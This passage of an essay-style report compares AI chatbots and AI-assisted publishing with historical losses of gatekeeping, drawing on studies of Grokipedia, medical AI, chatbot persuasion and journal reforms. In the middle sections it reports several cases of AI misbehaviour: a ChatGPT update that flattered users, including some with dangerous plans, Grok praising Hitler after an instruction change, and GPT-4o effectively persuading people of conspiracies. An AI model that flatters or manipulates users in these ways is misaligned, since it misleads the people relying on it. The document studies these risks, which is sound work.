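*Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) covers 1,000 of Wikipedia's most heavily revised articles and the Grokipedia articles on the same subjects, collected in September 2026. It sorts nearly 600,000 citations by type of source. The academic shares in the table are averages across articles.

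| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per 1,000 words | 34.0 | 21.8 |
| News reports, share of all citations | 43.5% | 30.9% |
| Academic share, history and society | 36% | 14% |
| Academic share, geography | 29% | 12% |
| Academic share, science and technology | 35% | 25% |
| Academic share, culture | 14% | under 5% |

News reports and academic work together make up 70% of Wikipedia's citations and roughly 41% of Grokipedia's. Posts by private individuals make up nearly five times as large a share of citations in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia, and advocacy groups and think tanks nearly three times as large a share. Grokipedia therefore relies less on work that an editor or referee has screened.

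This does not show that Grokipedia is less accurate. Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified sources by kind, not quality, and did not check whether they supported the text. A census table from a government website may be better evidence than a newspaper story about it. An AI did the classifying, and a second AI agreed with it on 82% of a test sample. Many of the paired articles had a similar mix of sources, but those on the Holocaust and the American Revolutionary War were among the pairs that differed most.

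According to Mehdizadeh and colleagues, Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia cited more sources that Wikipedia's editors rate as generally unreliable. But the pair also found more academic sites among its most-cited sources, which fits poorly with the new results. Grokipedia does not seem to be drawing volunteers away from Wikipedia. Leung and Strumpf studied 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies and found that those with a Grokipedia counterpart later received more visits and more human editing.

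### An AI doctor in a simulation

Unlike editors, doctors need a license to practice, which most American states have required since the late nineteenth century. Chatbots give medical advice without one. Patients still need a doctor for operations and most prescriptions, so chatbots mainly replace the first conversation, in which somebody decides whether a headache, for example, is an emergency.

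AI working alone has produced impressive results. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that tested MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors, on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), a preprint on an earlier version, describes the procedure. The AI starts with a short description of the patient, then asks questions, orders tests at realistic prices and decides when it has enough information to make a diagnosis. A separate program with the full case file answers, and makes up a plausible result if the AI orders a test that the real patient never had.

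According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system was right in 83% of these cases, while general physicians with reference materials were right in 36%. On more ordinary emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

Doctors had criticized the 2025 version as unfair. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) pointed out that Microsoft had tested only 21 physicians and had barred them from using textbooks or consulting colleagues. The *Science* study addressed part of this criticism by letting physicians use textbooks and search the internet, which raised their score from 22% to 36%, still far below the AI's. But these physicians were generalists working alone, and a hospital would normally send such cases to specialists or a team, whom Microsoft did not test. The simulation also did not measure patient outcomes. A study with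 real patients at a Boston hospital is meant to examine how the system performs in practice.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

A University of Oxford trial came closer to testing how most people use medical AI. Andrew Bean and colleagues published it in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 British adults short descriptions of a medical problem, written by doctors, and asked what the patient might have and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots, assigned at random, and the others used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

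The chatbots named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when the researchers gave them the full description directly. Participants using the same chatbots named one in less than 35% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 45%. They did no better on either measure than the people without a chatbot.

In the transcripts, the chatbot named a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of the conversations, so nearly 30 of the original 95 percentage points were lost because of what people typed. Many left out details that a doctor would have asked about. About as many points again were lost when people had to pick the right suggestion from a list that also contained wrong ones. Small differences in wording could change the advice a great deal. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in similar terms, but one was advised to go to hospital and the other to lie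 down in a dark room.

Besides knowing medicine, a doctor in that first conversation has to work out which facts are missing and then tell the patient plainly what to do. Neither task is difficult in Microsoft's simulation, because every question gets a clear answer from the case file and nobody has to act on the diagnosis. A strong system may therefore be of little help to a worried person who doesn't know which symptom matters.

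The Oxford trial used models from 2024, including GPT-4o. Newer ones are much better at medicine and may ask more questions, which could repair the first loss but not necessarily the second. Most tests of newer systems have not included members of the public. In early 2026, for example, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York gave written cases to ChatGPT Health, a version of the chatbot made for medical questions. It underestimated the urgency of about half of the true emergencies. It was also more likely to play down borderline cases when the description included friends or relatives who thought the symptoms were minor.

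GPT-4o did help people with medical training. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, used it to read clinicians' notes during visits and warn them of possible mistakes. OpenAI and Penda reported in 2025 that, over 39,849 visits, clinicians with this help made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients did not report clearly better recoveries. The clinicians had already asked the questions and could judge the advice, so neither of the problems in the Oxford study arose in the same way. OpenAI had an interest in the result, but the two studies together suggest that who uses the model can matter more than the model itself.

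### The argument that chatbots strengthen expert opinion

Social media may be a better standard for judging chatbots than good doctors and careful editors. Most people with a question late at night have neither to ask, and for the past fifteen years many have turned to social media. The philosopher Dan Williams argues that chatbots spread expert consensus more widely than social media does.

Social media companies earn money from attention, and outrageous posts hold attention better than accurate ones. AI companies, by contrast, sell much of their product to programmers, lawyers and scientists, who notice mistakes and can switch to a rival. Training a model to be reliable for these customers also makes it fairly reliable on vaccines. Chatbots also explain the evidence at whatever level the reader wants, without losing patience or embarrassing anyone in public.

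Thabo Mbeki, for example, could not tell from websites which papers specialists believed. If he asked a current chatbot whether HIV causes AIDS, it would immediately answer yes and explain why Peter Duesberg's arguments failed. The NPR and NewsGuard test suggests a similar advantage over search engines, which can leave the reader with a list of pages that repeat the propaganda.

The strongest evidence comes from experiments on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. Participants then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to change their minds. A control group talked with it about something unrelated. Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, and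 the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading.

Psychologists had generally thought that such beliefs met emotional needs and that evidence would do little to change them. Costello and colleagues then varied the AI's instructions and found that the conversations worked mainly because the AI supplied facts that answered each person's own reasons. The conversations lost most of their effect when the AI had to argue without evidence. In a 2025 experiment led by Esther Boissin, they worked about as well when participants believed they were talking to a human expert. The result has held up, although the same researchers were involved in much of this later work.

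These experiments show what a chatbot can do when researchers tell it to argue for the truth with people who have agreed to listen. In ordinary use, people choose what to ask and can end the conversation.

### Flattery, owners and a few firms

Costello, Pennycook, Rand and others tested the reverse case in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), where GPT-4o argued either for or against a theory that the participant was unsure about. A version without safeguards raised belief as effectively as it lowered it, and the ordinary version did nearly as well. Participants also rated the AI more favorably when it argued for the conspiracy. A later conversation could reverse the increase in belief, and telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less able to promote the theories. So chatbots do not inherently move people toward the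 truth, and their effect depends heavily on their instructions.

Commercial pressure can skew those instructions towards flattery, because people like agreement and companies train chatbots partly on users' ratings. Steve Rathje and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025) that people preferred chatbots that agreed with them about politics and regarded them as unbiased. Short conversations with these chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effect. Users will accept flattery when they want support in an argument, though not when they need accuracy, as a lawyer does with citations.

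Flattery weakens the case for chatbots most on questions where people already hold a firm opinion. It matters less on the many questions where they have no view, such as whether two medicines are safe to take together.

Owners can also change the answers directly. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, which xAI blamed on an unauthorized change to its instructions. That July, after xAI had told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, Grok praised Hitler. Both episodes were crude enough that users noticed within hours, and xAI reversed the changes. A slight but consistent bias in a chatbot's choice of sources would be much harder to notice. Researchers could measure Grokipedia's choice of sources because its articles, unlike most chatbot answers, are public and the same for everyone.

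Competition limits what an owner can do, since users who distrust Grok can move to ChatGPT or Claude. But a handful of companies supply most of the answers, so one company's decision can affect millions of people. In April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, OpenAI released an update that made it flatter users, including some who described dangerous plans. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

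Errors are also harder to correct when they occur in a private conversation. James Gordon Bennett could expose the *Sun*'s moon story because he could buy the paper and read it. When a chatbot misleads one person about a drug, no rival or specialist sees the answer, and the next person to ask may get a different one.

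## What the cases share and where they differ

The six historical cases are old enough to judge, but it is too early to know whether the harms linked to chatbots and AI-written papers will fall as new institutions mature. The table gives a verdict for each case on the four tests, with a short reason.

| Case | Timing | Fit | Recovery | Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witch-hunting manuals | Weak: more first trials after years of heavy printing, but not nearer the presses | Fail: the pope had backed Kramer's campaign | Fail: trials fell because higher courts supervised judges, while the manuals still circulated | Fail: Perotti warned of corrupt texts, not persecution |
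| Luther and the Index | Partial: revolt and wars followed, but Bohemia had a religious war before printing | Partial: the Church had suppressed heresy, but not quarrels over rents or crowns | Fail: censorship did not prevent war in the Low Countries | Partial: a papal order of 1501 anticipated forbidden books, not wars |
| English press licensing | Partial: false reports spread after 1641, but so did a political crisis; 1695 was calmer | Weak: the House of Commons itself published the *Remonstrance* | Fail: Temple's inflated figure appeared after licensing returned | Partial: in 1695 people correctly predicted heresy and piracy |
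| Penny press | Fail: older papers did the worst incitement before the 1834 riots | Fail: party papers had never offered impartial news | Partial: abusive language faded as independent papers spread, but it was older than the penny press | Fail: the warnings were too vague |
| Medical licensing | Unknown: no reliable national death figures before 1900 | Partial: the laws excluded few healers, and doctors' own drugs were dangerous | Pass: deaths in childbirth fell after states licensed midwives | Pass: Ezra Lovett's death in 1809 had shown the danger |
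| Early web | Fail: Botswana had the same websites and treated its patients | Partial: websites lacked certification, but journals had published the claims first | Fail: courts, activists and the cabinet changed South Africa's policy | Pass: trials had already measured what AZT could prevent |

No case passes all four tests. Medical licensing comes closest, but its evidence of recovery concerns midwives, whom the states in the study were licensing for the first time. That evidence shows that licensing could save lives, but it does not prove that the earlier repeals had cost any. South Africa passes the foresight test only in a limited sense, because people could foresee what would happen if a government withheld an effective drug, which is different from foreseeing what would happen if anyone could publish online.

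Some of these verdicts are debatable. A historian who thinks the London pamphlets did more to bring about the conquest of Ireland might conclude that England passes on timing. The failures on recovery are harder to dispute, because in four of the six cases the harm ended for some other reason or continued after controls returned.

### How long the gaps lasted

The length of a transition gap depends on the dates one chooses. Each starting date below marks an event that put publishing or medical practice beyond the old gatekeeper's control. Each end date marks a rule or practice that took over at least one of the gatekeeper's functions.

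| Case | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witch-hunting manuals | 1487: the *Malleus* is on sale | 1624: Paris requires appeals in witchcraft cases | 137 years |
| Luther and the Index | 1517: the ninety-five theses | 1564: the Index gains general rules for censors | 47 years, mainly in Italy |
| English licensing, first collapse | 1641: Parliament abolishes Star Chamber | 1643: Parliament restores licensing | 2 years |
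| English licensing, final lapse | 1695: the Licensing Act lapses | 1710: the Copyright Act | 15 years |
| Penny press | 1833: the *Sun* appears | 1923: editors adopt a code of ethics | 90 years |
| Medical licensing | 1844: New York drops most penalties | 1889: the Supreme Court upholds licensing | 45 years |
| Early web | 1993: the first popular browser | 2006: Wikipedia has most of its present rules | 13 years |

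Other choices give very different lengths. The penny press's gap could end in 1835, if correction by rivals is enough, or in the late 1970s, if newspapers also had to give the parties balanced attention. For medicine, using the strong state laws of 1877 would give a gap of 33 years.

The gaps between the loss of old controls and the arrival of new ones seem to shrink over time, but England had a partial successor to press licensing within fifteen years of its lapse in 1695, almost as quickly as the web got its own. Both successors could build on existing institutions, an advantage that the penny press lacked.

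Understanding what a change has done can take even longer. Dewar observed that the important effects of printing were not clear for more than a century, and he expected those of computer networks to take decades to emerge.

### Patterns and their exceptions

False claims did the most damage when officials acted on them. Judges executed people for witchcraft, Parliament confiscated Irish land, and South Africa's health ministry withheld AIDS drugs. Fewer people died where officials refused to act on the same ideas. The Western Cape supplied the drugs against national policy, and the Spanish Inquisition almost stopped executing people for witchcraft while many Spaniards still believed in witches. The moon hoax may have fooled most of New York, but readers lost little more than the price of a pamphlet.

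The pattern has exceptions. British parents refused the MMR vaccine while health officials kept recommending it, and measles came back. Samuel Thomson held no office when he treated Ezra Lovett. The pattern may also partly reflect record-keeping, because courts and ministries leave documents that historians can count, whereas nobody counted the babies harmed by morphine syrup.

Established gatekeepers also supplied or endorsed many of the falsehoods. The pope's letter helped sell the *Malleus*, Dublin officials edited the Irish testimony, and scientific journals published both Duesberg and Wakefield. In such cases a stronger gatekeeper might have spread the error further. But other falsehoods came from outsiders. Richard Adams Locke wrote the moon hoax for an upstart newspaper, and an employee of a delivery company libeled John Seigenthaler on Wikipedia. Endorsed falsehoods may also be overrepresented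 among famous cases, since an endorsement helps a claim spread and be remembered.

Certification and correction generally outlasted screening. Parliament revived press licensing in 1643, 1662 and 1685, but it still ended in 1695, while libel law and copyright registration continued. But some screening has lasted. The Roman Index survived until 1966. Medical licensing, which excludes people from practice much as screening excludes texts, has lasted for well over a century. Wikipedia added screening in 2005 and still requires an account to create an article. Screening seems to last when there are few ways around it. Wikipedia controls its own website and a state can prosecute unlicensed doctors, but a German prince who banned a pamphlet could do little about printers in the next territory.

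### The transitions that nobody remembers

These patterns come from a small, non-random sample. Historians write more about upheavals than about changes that caused no trouble, which creates selection bias. Suppose gatekeepers lost control fifty times and serious harm followed in five cases. If historians wrote about all five but only five of the others, half of the recorded cases would involve serious harm, although the true rate was one in ten.

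Some possible calm cases are easy to find. Physicists have been reading papers on arXiv before peer review since 1991 without any obvious disaster. Sweden abolished most press censorship in 1766, and Britain stopped licensing plays in 1968. But picking cases because they look calm would bias the comparison in the opposite direction. A better approach would be to list every repeal of a censorship or licensing law in a group of countries before finding out what happened after each one.

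Radio is another possible case. Americans owned 6,000 radio sets in 1922 and 44 million in 1940, according to *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020), and the early fears about radio's effect on children have practically disappeared. But radio is an imperfect test of the instability claim because station managers decided what to broadcast.

Selection bias can hide harm as well. Corruption after a newspaper closes, for example, makes a dull story that historians could easily miss.

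### Whether the press made print reliable

The comparison also depends on what ends a transition gap. Elizabeth Eisenstein, whose history of printing influenced both Shirky and Dewar, argued that the press gave texts "fixity." Scribes introduced new mistakes each time they copied a book, but a printer could produce hundreds of nearly identical copies. Scholars in distant cities could then work from the same text, which helped modern science develop.

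The historian Adrian Johns disputed this in *The Nature of the Book* (1998), arguing that people had to make print trustworthy. Early printed books were often inaccurate or pirated. Other printers hastily copied Galileo's drawings of the moon, for example, and for decades readers had trouble finding a reliable edition.

The Royal Society of London was one place where they did so. Whiki's *Johns 1998*, a set of reading notes on Johns's book, describes the society's methods. The society kept a register, modeled on that of the Stationers' Company, to record who had made a discovery and when. It also asked selected members to "peruse" new books and report back, so that the others could rely on their judgment. Both forms of certification required people to agree on rules and follow them.

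Eisenstein replied in 2002 that Johns had conflated the first printing shops with the industrial presses of the nineteenth century and thought nothing of "jumping over hundreds of years" (quoted in Williams, 2004, *Analytical Intellectual Biography of Elizabeth L. Eisenstein*). Johns answered that both of them thought print enormously important and that he was explaining why differently. In a later book review, Johns (2006) still called the press only one factor in making texts uniform.

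Peter Stallybrass agrees with Eisenstein about the size of the printing revolution but thinks books were the wrong place to look for it. Printers also produced millions of blank forms, especially indulgences. Gutenberg interrupted work on his Bible to print 2,000 indulgences, and one printer made 142,950 for a Spanish monastery in 1499–1500. The Church was therefore a major customer of the trade that later spread Luther's attack on indulgences.

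If Eisenstein is right, better technology may do much to restore trust, whereas Johns's view implies that the gap left by the old gatekeepers lasts until somebody builds a successor. The cases mostly favor Johns, since Wikipedia's software did not determine which sources its editors should trust, and better drugs did not reach South African patients until the government changed its policy. But cheap paper and larger audiences made independent newspapers profitable long before editors wrote a code of ethics, so technology and markets also helped restore trust.

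### Printing as a metaphor and the cycle of panics

The literary scholar Elyse Graham argues that people compare computers with the printing press partly because the comparison sells. Publishers put Gutenberg's name in the titles of books about the internet, even when the writers doubt that media change in sudden revolutions. Technology companies attract investors by promising such a revolution. The comparison is also conveniently vague. "The printing press" can mean a machine, the book trade or centuries of social change, so a speaker need not say which effect will happen again.

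Naming an institution, a function and a harm in each case removes some of this vagueness, but it does not show that the cases belong together. The repeal of medical licensing and the rise of Wikipedia have little in common except that an older gatekeeper lost influence.

Orben criticizes the fears themselves, which in her account follow a cycle. The public first becomes alarmed about a new technology, often because children use it. In 1941, for example, the pediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Once the public is alarmed, politicians turn to scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch because they have no theory to carry over from the previous technology, and a newer technology arrives before they can give useful advice. Orben's cycle is a good reason to distrust general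 alarm, but it doesn't show whether a particular warning is right.

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, apply this account to AI and elections. They argue that AI had little influence on the 2024 elections compared with politicians who were willing to lie, although many people had predicted a flood of persuasive AI-generated falsehoods. Simon and Altay had called such fears overblown in *Misinformation reloaded?* the year before the elections.

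Their main reason is that voters are hard to persuade by any means. *Don't Panic (Yet)* cites an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had no average effect on which candidates Americans chose in general elections. In another experiment, a campaign showed 1.7 million voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. Studies covering 40 countries found that people are good at recognizing false news but too skeptical of true news.

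Critics of this view accept that 2024 was calmer than many had feared, but *Countdown to the Midterms* (Linzer and Harper, 2025) warns against mistaking that calm for stability. Campaigns have since used far more AI. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that by October 2026 researchers had identified more than $137 million in spending on AI-generated political advertisements, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. The experience of 2024 is therefore limited evidence about the effects of heavier use, although the spending figures do not show that the advertisements changed any votes.

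Others think the sceptics are measuring the wrong harm. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) agrees that deceptive fakes were rarer than expected in 2024 but argues that a focus on deception hides other uses, such as efforts to dominate public discussion. According to research cited in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026), deepfakes are more likely to reduce trust in elections and the media than to change opinions of a candidate. Experts interviewed in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) also worry that voters will start to doubt what is real. If people already distrust true news too much, added doubt could do more damage than a few successful lies.

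Advertisements may rarely change voters' minds, but the evidence on elections also leaves out the most harmful pattern in the historical cases, in which a leader's decision does harm without mass persuasion. Mbeki did not have to persuade millions of people before his government withheld AIDS drugs.

### How AI differs from earlier media

AI has spread faster than any of the earlier media. ChatGPT reached half a billion weekly users in less than two and a half years. Speed makes harm more likely where a successor to the old gatekeepers needs new laws or trained people, because legislatures and medical schools cannot work much faster than they used to. Speed helps where a company can correct a system for everyone at once, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT's flattery. Radio also spread very quickly in the United States, so speed alone does not reliably predict disaster.

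AI differs from early print because a few firms control it. The press moved power from the Church to hundreds of competing printers, whereas chatbots draw readers away from thousands of publishers toward a handful of companies. *Will Power Return to the Clouds?* (Torkestani and Mansouri, 2025) compares these companies with the Church that condemned Galileo and finds similar central control over what counts as true, but on a global scale and at much greater speed. The comparison is limited because the Inquisition could imprison Galileo, while a dissatisfied chatbot user can switch to a rival.

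Concentration spreads each mistake further and means that a government that wants to control the answers has only a few companies to pressure. It can also make misuse easier to detect. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories in real news outlets (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Editors had accepted the stories one at a time, while OpenAI could look for a pattern across accounts.

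The greatest difference is that AI can check claims as well as produce them. A printing press could copy a refutation as easily as a falsehood, but could not check either. In tests by the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories. But Ahmed, who worked on the tests, reports that most of the chatbots could not recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves.

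This ability reduces harm most where the check does not rely on an AI's judgment, as when Lean verifies a proof or a program looks up a reference. It could increase harm if people treat agreement between two AI systems as independent confirmation, since the second may repeat the first one's mistake, as the AI reviews of conference papers suggest. Achim's model does not address what happens when checking becomes easier along with writing. Checking has already become easier for formal proofs, but not for the facts behind a drug trial, which no program can check from the manuscript.

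## Ways to manage the loss of gatekeeping

Some journals are responding to the growing number of AI-assisted papers with submission fees, limits on how many papers an author may send, and AI tools that check manuscripts. The European Union has started to require labels on AI-generated material, and news publishers want AI companies to pay for the articles that chatbots use. Most of these measures have a rough precedent in the historical cases.

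### Fees, deposits and quotas

When a paper took months to write, few authors could flood a journal with submissions. Now that papers take less time, a submission fee restores some of that limit. Munger's *Peer Review 2027* suggests fees as one way to slow authors down if better tools cannot keep up with them. Economists are already used to fees. *The Price of Submission* (Fourie, 2026) surveyed 500 economics journals in July 2026 and found that 113 charged one, including 68% of the top fifty but only 2% of the bottom fifty. The median fee was $143.

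*One Prompt, One Paper* (Lopez-Lira and Seyfi, 2026) makes the most direct argument for submission fees. As Achim summarizes it, a journal that sets its fee at the best level can prevent the losses that a flood of AI-assisted submissions would otherwise cause. Finding that level is harder. In Fourie's model, authors submit to a journal if the expected gain from publishing there rather than at the next journal down exceeds the fee. Authors who find the fee too high may send the paper to that next journal, which must then find the referees. The profession saves referees' time only if authors give up, try fewer journals or choose journals that use fewer referees.

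A flat fee costs the author of a good paper as much as the author of a bad one. A refundable deposit falls mainly on bad papers. Suppose that referees pass 90% of sound papers and 20% of unsound ones, as in the earlier example of a swamped journal. The journal takes a $300 deposit and returns it if the paper passes, and acceptance is worth $1,000 to the author. An author whose paper has a chance *p* of passing gains by submitting if

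*p* × $1,000 > (1 − *p*) × $300.

For an unsound paper, the expected gain is $200 and the expected loss is $240, so the author doesn't submit it. For a sound paper, the expected gain is $900 and the expected loss is $30. A flat fee would have to exceed $200 to keep the unsound paper out, and every author who submitted would pay it. After the flood in the earlier example, a third of accepted papers were sound. If the deposit kept away two thirds of the unsound submissions, that share would rise to 60%.

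The deposit would hurt poorer authors most. A researcher who earns $500 a month would have to hand over more than half a month's pay, with a one-in-ten chance of losing it on a sound paper. For someone earning $8,000, the deposit is less than 4% of a month's pay. It would not stop an author whose university pays a $5,000 bonus per publication, because that author would on average gain $1,000 and lose $240 by submitting an unsound paper. Waivers would help, and Fourie found 88 journals that offer them to authors in low-income countries, but a paper mill could recruit authors who qualify.

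Deposits also fail if authors overrate their own work. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, cites a survey at a computer science conference where the median author expected a 70% chance of acceptance, though only about 25% of papers were accepted. An author who wrongly put an unsound paper's chances at 70% would expect to gain $700 and lose $90.

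A quota requires less self-knowledge, because authors only have to know which of their own papers is best. At one large AI conference, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than the reviewers' scores did. Lawford shows that if the quality of an author's drafts is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best *K* of *M* drafts have an average quality of

1 − (*K* + 1) ÷ [2(*M* + 1)].

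If each author may submit only a limited number of papers, AI could improve the work referees see by making drafts easier to produce. Suppose an author may submit two papers and the quality of drafts is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best two of ten drafts will average 0.86. If AI raises the number of drafts to twenty without changing their quality, the best two will average 0.93.

Several journals adopted submission quotas in 2026. The machine-learning journal TMLR did so after its submissions tripled in a year and many people sent in four to six papers within a week or two. arXiv now lets each submitter post two papers a month, but that limit affects few people. It would allow sixteen papers in eight months, and Nee and colleagues found that only 0.49% of mathematics authors had their names on ten or more arXiv papers in the first eight months of 2026, up from 0.21% a year earlier.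 Quotas also do nothing about new authors, and co-authors can take turns submitting. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) adds that authors who use AI will respond to quotas by putting more claims and pages into each paper, so the total work of checking may still grow. *California Management Review* found its caps insufficient and added fees in September.

Commercial publishers that measure success by the number of submissions think it too risky to do anything that might put authors off, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Manuscript Submissions Are Up, That's Good, Right?* (2025).

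The reform of American medical schools seems to have saved lives, but it also made the schools harder to enter and kept out many poor, rural and Black students.

### Paid reviewers, AI checkers and shared evidence

Journals could instead check more. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, measure the problem as verification pressure:

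pressure = claims received × cost of checking one ÷ checking capacity.

If a journal receives 1,000 papers, each takes six hours to check and its reviewers have 6,000 hours, the pressure is 1 and they can check everything. If submissions triple, the pressure rises to 3 and reviewers can properly check only a third of the papers. A tool that cut the time per paper to two hours would bring the pressure back to 1.

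Reviewers judge the remaining papers by surface signs, such as a high score on a standard test. If the errors in those quick judgments vary as much as the papers' true quality does, the formula that You and colleagues use shows the correlation between a paper's score and its quality falling from 1 to 0.83 when the pressure reaches 3. That formula treats every paper's score as a blend of careful and quick judgment, although their stated assumption is that each paper gets one or the other. Under that assumption, the correlation falls to about 0.77.

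When reviewers can't keep up, authors have more to gain from polish and less from careful research. In the model, once the return on polish is high enough, authors stop trying to get things right. Famous journals are vulnerable too, because their prestige dates from when reviewers could keep up.

You and colleagues therefore oppose AI tools that imitate human reviews. They want AI to run submitted code, repeat experiments with different random starting points and link each claim to its evidence. Reviewers would spend their time on papers that had passed a first check, and journals would audit a random sample of what they accept. Even rare audits can deter cheating if the penalty is large. If a journal audits 5% of its papers, an author who gains $1,000 from a fake result will be deterred if getting caught costs more than $20,000. The risk of losing a career worth more than that would deter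 a professor, but not somebody who submits under a false name and has nothing to lose.

All of this requires authors to share their data and code, and even then a paper's evidence is hard to find. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) proposes that authors add a "blueprint" to each paper, a diagram that connects every claim to the evidence and assumptions behind it. Authors draw the diagram once, and each reader can then check a single link without reconstructing the whole argument. The idea comes from mathematicians who divide a long theorem into small pieces before translating it into Lean. Ma has built only a prototype so far, and an AI that can write a plausible paper can probably draw a convincing blueprint for it.

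Ma doubts that better AI alone will solve the problem, because paper mills can keep using cheap, unreliable models. The strongest objection to AI checkers is that authors can learn to satisfy them. In a 2024 experiment at the AI conference NeurIPS, an AI assistant helped authors comply with a checklist, but authors could also pass with made-up justifications. Jessica Hullman argues in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) that authors can game any automated rule for allocating reviewers' attention, so journals should state which assumptions and side effects they will accept.

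Fourie's paper on peer review and reputation shows how this gaming affects the value of a journal's approval. Authors can run the same AI before they submit and fix whatever it flags. If fixing is easy enough, the AI passes every paper it reads. But rejecting papers unread also makes approval less valuable. Some of those papers are good, so rejection is weaker evidence that a paper is bad, and acceptance does less to distinguish a paper from the rest. In Fourie's main example, reviewers read a quarter of submissions, and an AI that authors cannot yet game screens the rest, passing 75% of the good papers and 20% of the weak ones. Using the AI makes the journal's approval more valuable than rejecting the unread papers would, but only if more than 41% of submissions are good.

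UC Davis' *Fighting Fire with Fire* explains that an AI checker less reliable than a human reviewer can still help if it takes over routine work and reviewers spend the time saved on harder questions. The benefit disappears if reviewers let AI do their thinking. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) warns that a journal could then receive more reports but less information.

Paying reviewers is simpler. In experiments that Achim cites, reviewers responded to money and to social incentives, yet only ten of the 500 economics journals reported paying referees in any form. Submission fees could cover part of the cost. If a journal sends half of its submissions to two referees each, it needs one report per submission on average, so a $143 fee would provide $143 per report. That would pay for perhaps an hour or two of a specialist's time.

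The Spanish Inquisition's treatment of witchcraft is a good precedent for putting resources into checking claims. Alonso de Salazar Frías's inquiries saved lives because the Inquisition acted on them and could make its tribunals follow the new rules of evidence.

### Signatures, identity and vouching

If nobody can check every text, readers may have to rely on knowing where a text came from. A group that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC has developed a standard for signing photographs, video and other files. A camera using the standard computes a short code from each picture and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the image since. An editor who crops the picture can add a signed record of the change.

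Identity checks confirm that an author exists and works at the institution listed on the paper. With vouching, an established member of a community recommends a newcomer and risks some of their own standing, as when an experienced arXiv author endorses a first-time submitter.

Digital signatures would have stopped some forgeries of the past. Sir Phelim O'Neill could not have signed his forged royal commission with the king's key, and Richard Adams Locke could not have signed his moon story as a supplement to a Scottish journal. But a signature shows who is responsible for a claim, not whether it is true, and many of the worst falsehoods had genuine sources. The pope did issue the bull that Heinrich Kramer reprinted, and Peter Duesberg was a molecular biologist at Berkeley.

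Relying on sources also favors people who are already well known. Fourie's model shows that this can happen even when reviewers don't know who wrote a paper, because readers do know and use the author's reputation to judge papers that no journal has approved. The table applies Fourie's example rates to two hypothetical groups of authors and shows the chance that an unapproved paper is good for each group.

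| Authors | Journal rejects unread papers | AI screens them |
|---|---|---|
| Group whose papers are good 60% of the time | 53% | 25% |
| Group whose papers are good 20% of the time | 16% | 5% |
| Gap | 37 points | 20 points |

Here, rejecting unread papers leaves a wider gap between the two groups. If the groups' papers are good 90% and 70% of the time, the AI leaves the wider gap, at 33 points compared with 23 for rejection. In both cases, a journal's rule for papers it has no time to read affects how much an author gains from a good reputation. Formal vouching would probably add to insiders' advantage at a time when AI has begun to help researchers outside the famous universities publish more.

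### Liability, labels and corrections

After licensing lapsed in 1695, England punished authors and printers once they had published. Most proposals to hold people responsible for AI-generated material work the same way. They let anyone publish, but require someone to disclose how the text was made, answer for mistakes or correct them.

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest labeling rules, and they began to apply on August 2, 2026. Companies must tell people when they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious, and must put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text, images, audio and video. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to give systems already on the market until December 2 to add these marks. Organizations must disclose any deepfakes they publish and label AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and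 somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

The exception for edited text gives editors a new role, since the absence of a label should mean that somebody takes responsibility for the article. But readers cannot tell whether the editor spent an hour on it or ten seconds. The duties are also too new for anyone to know whether they work.

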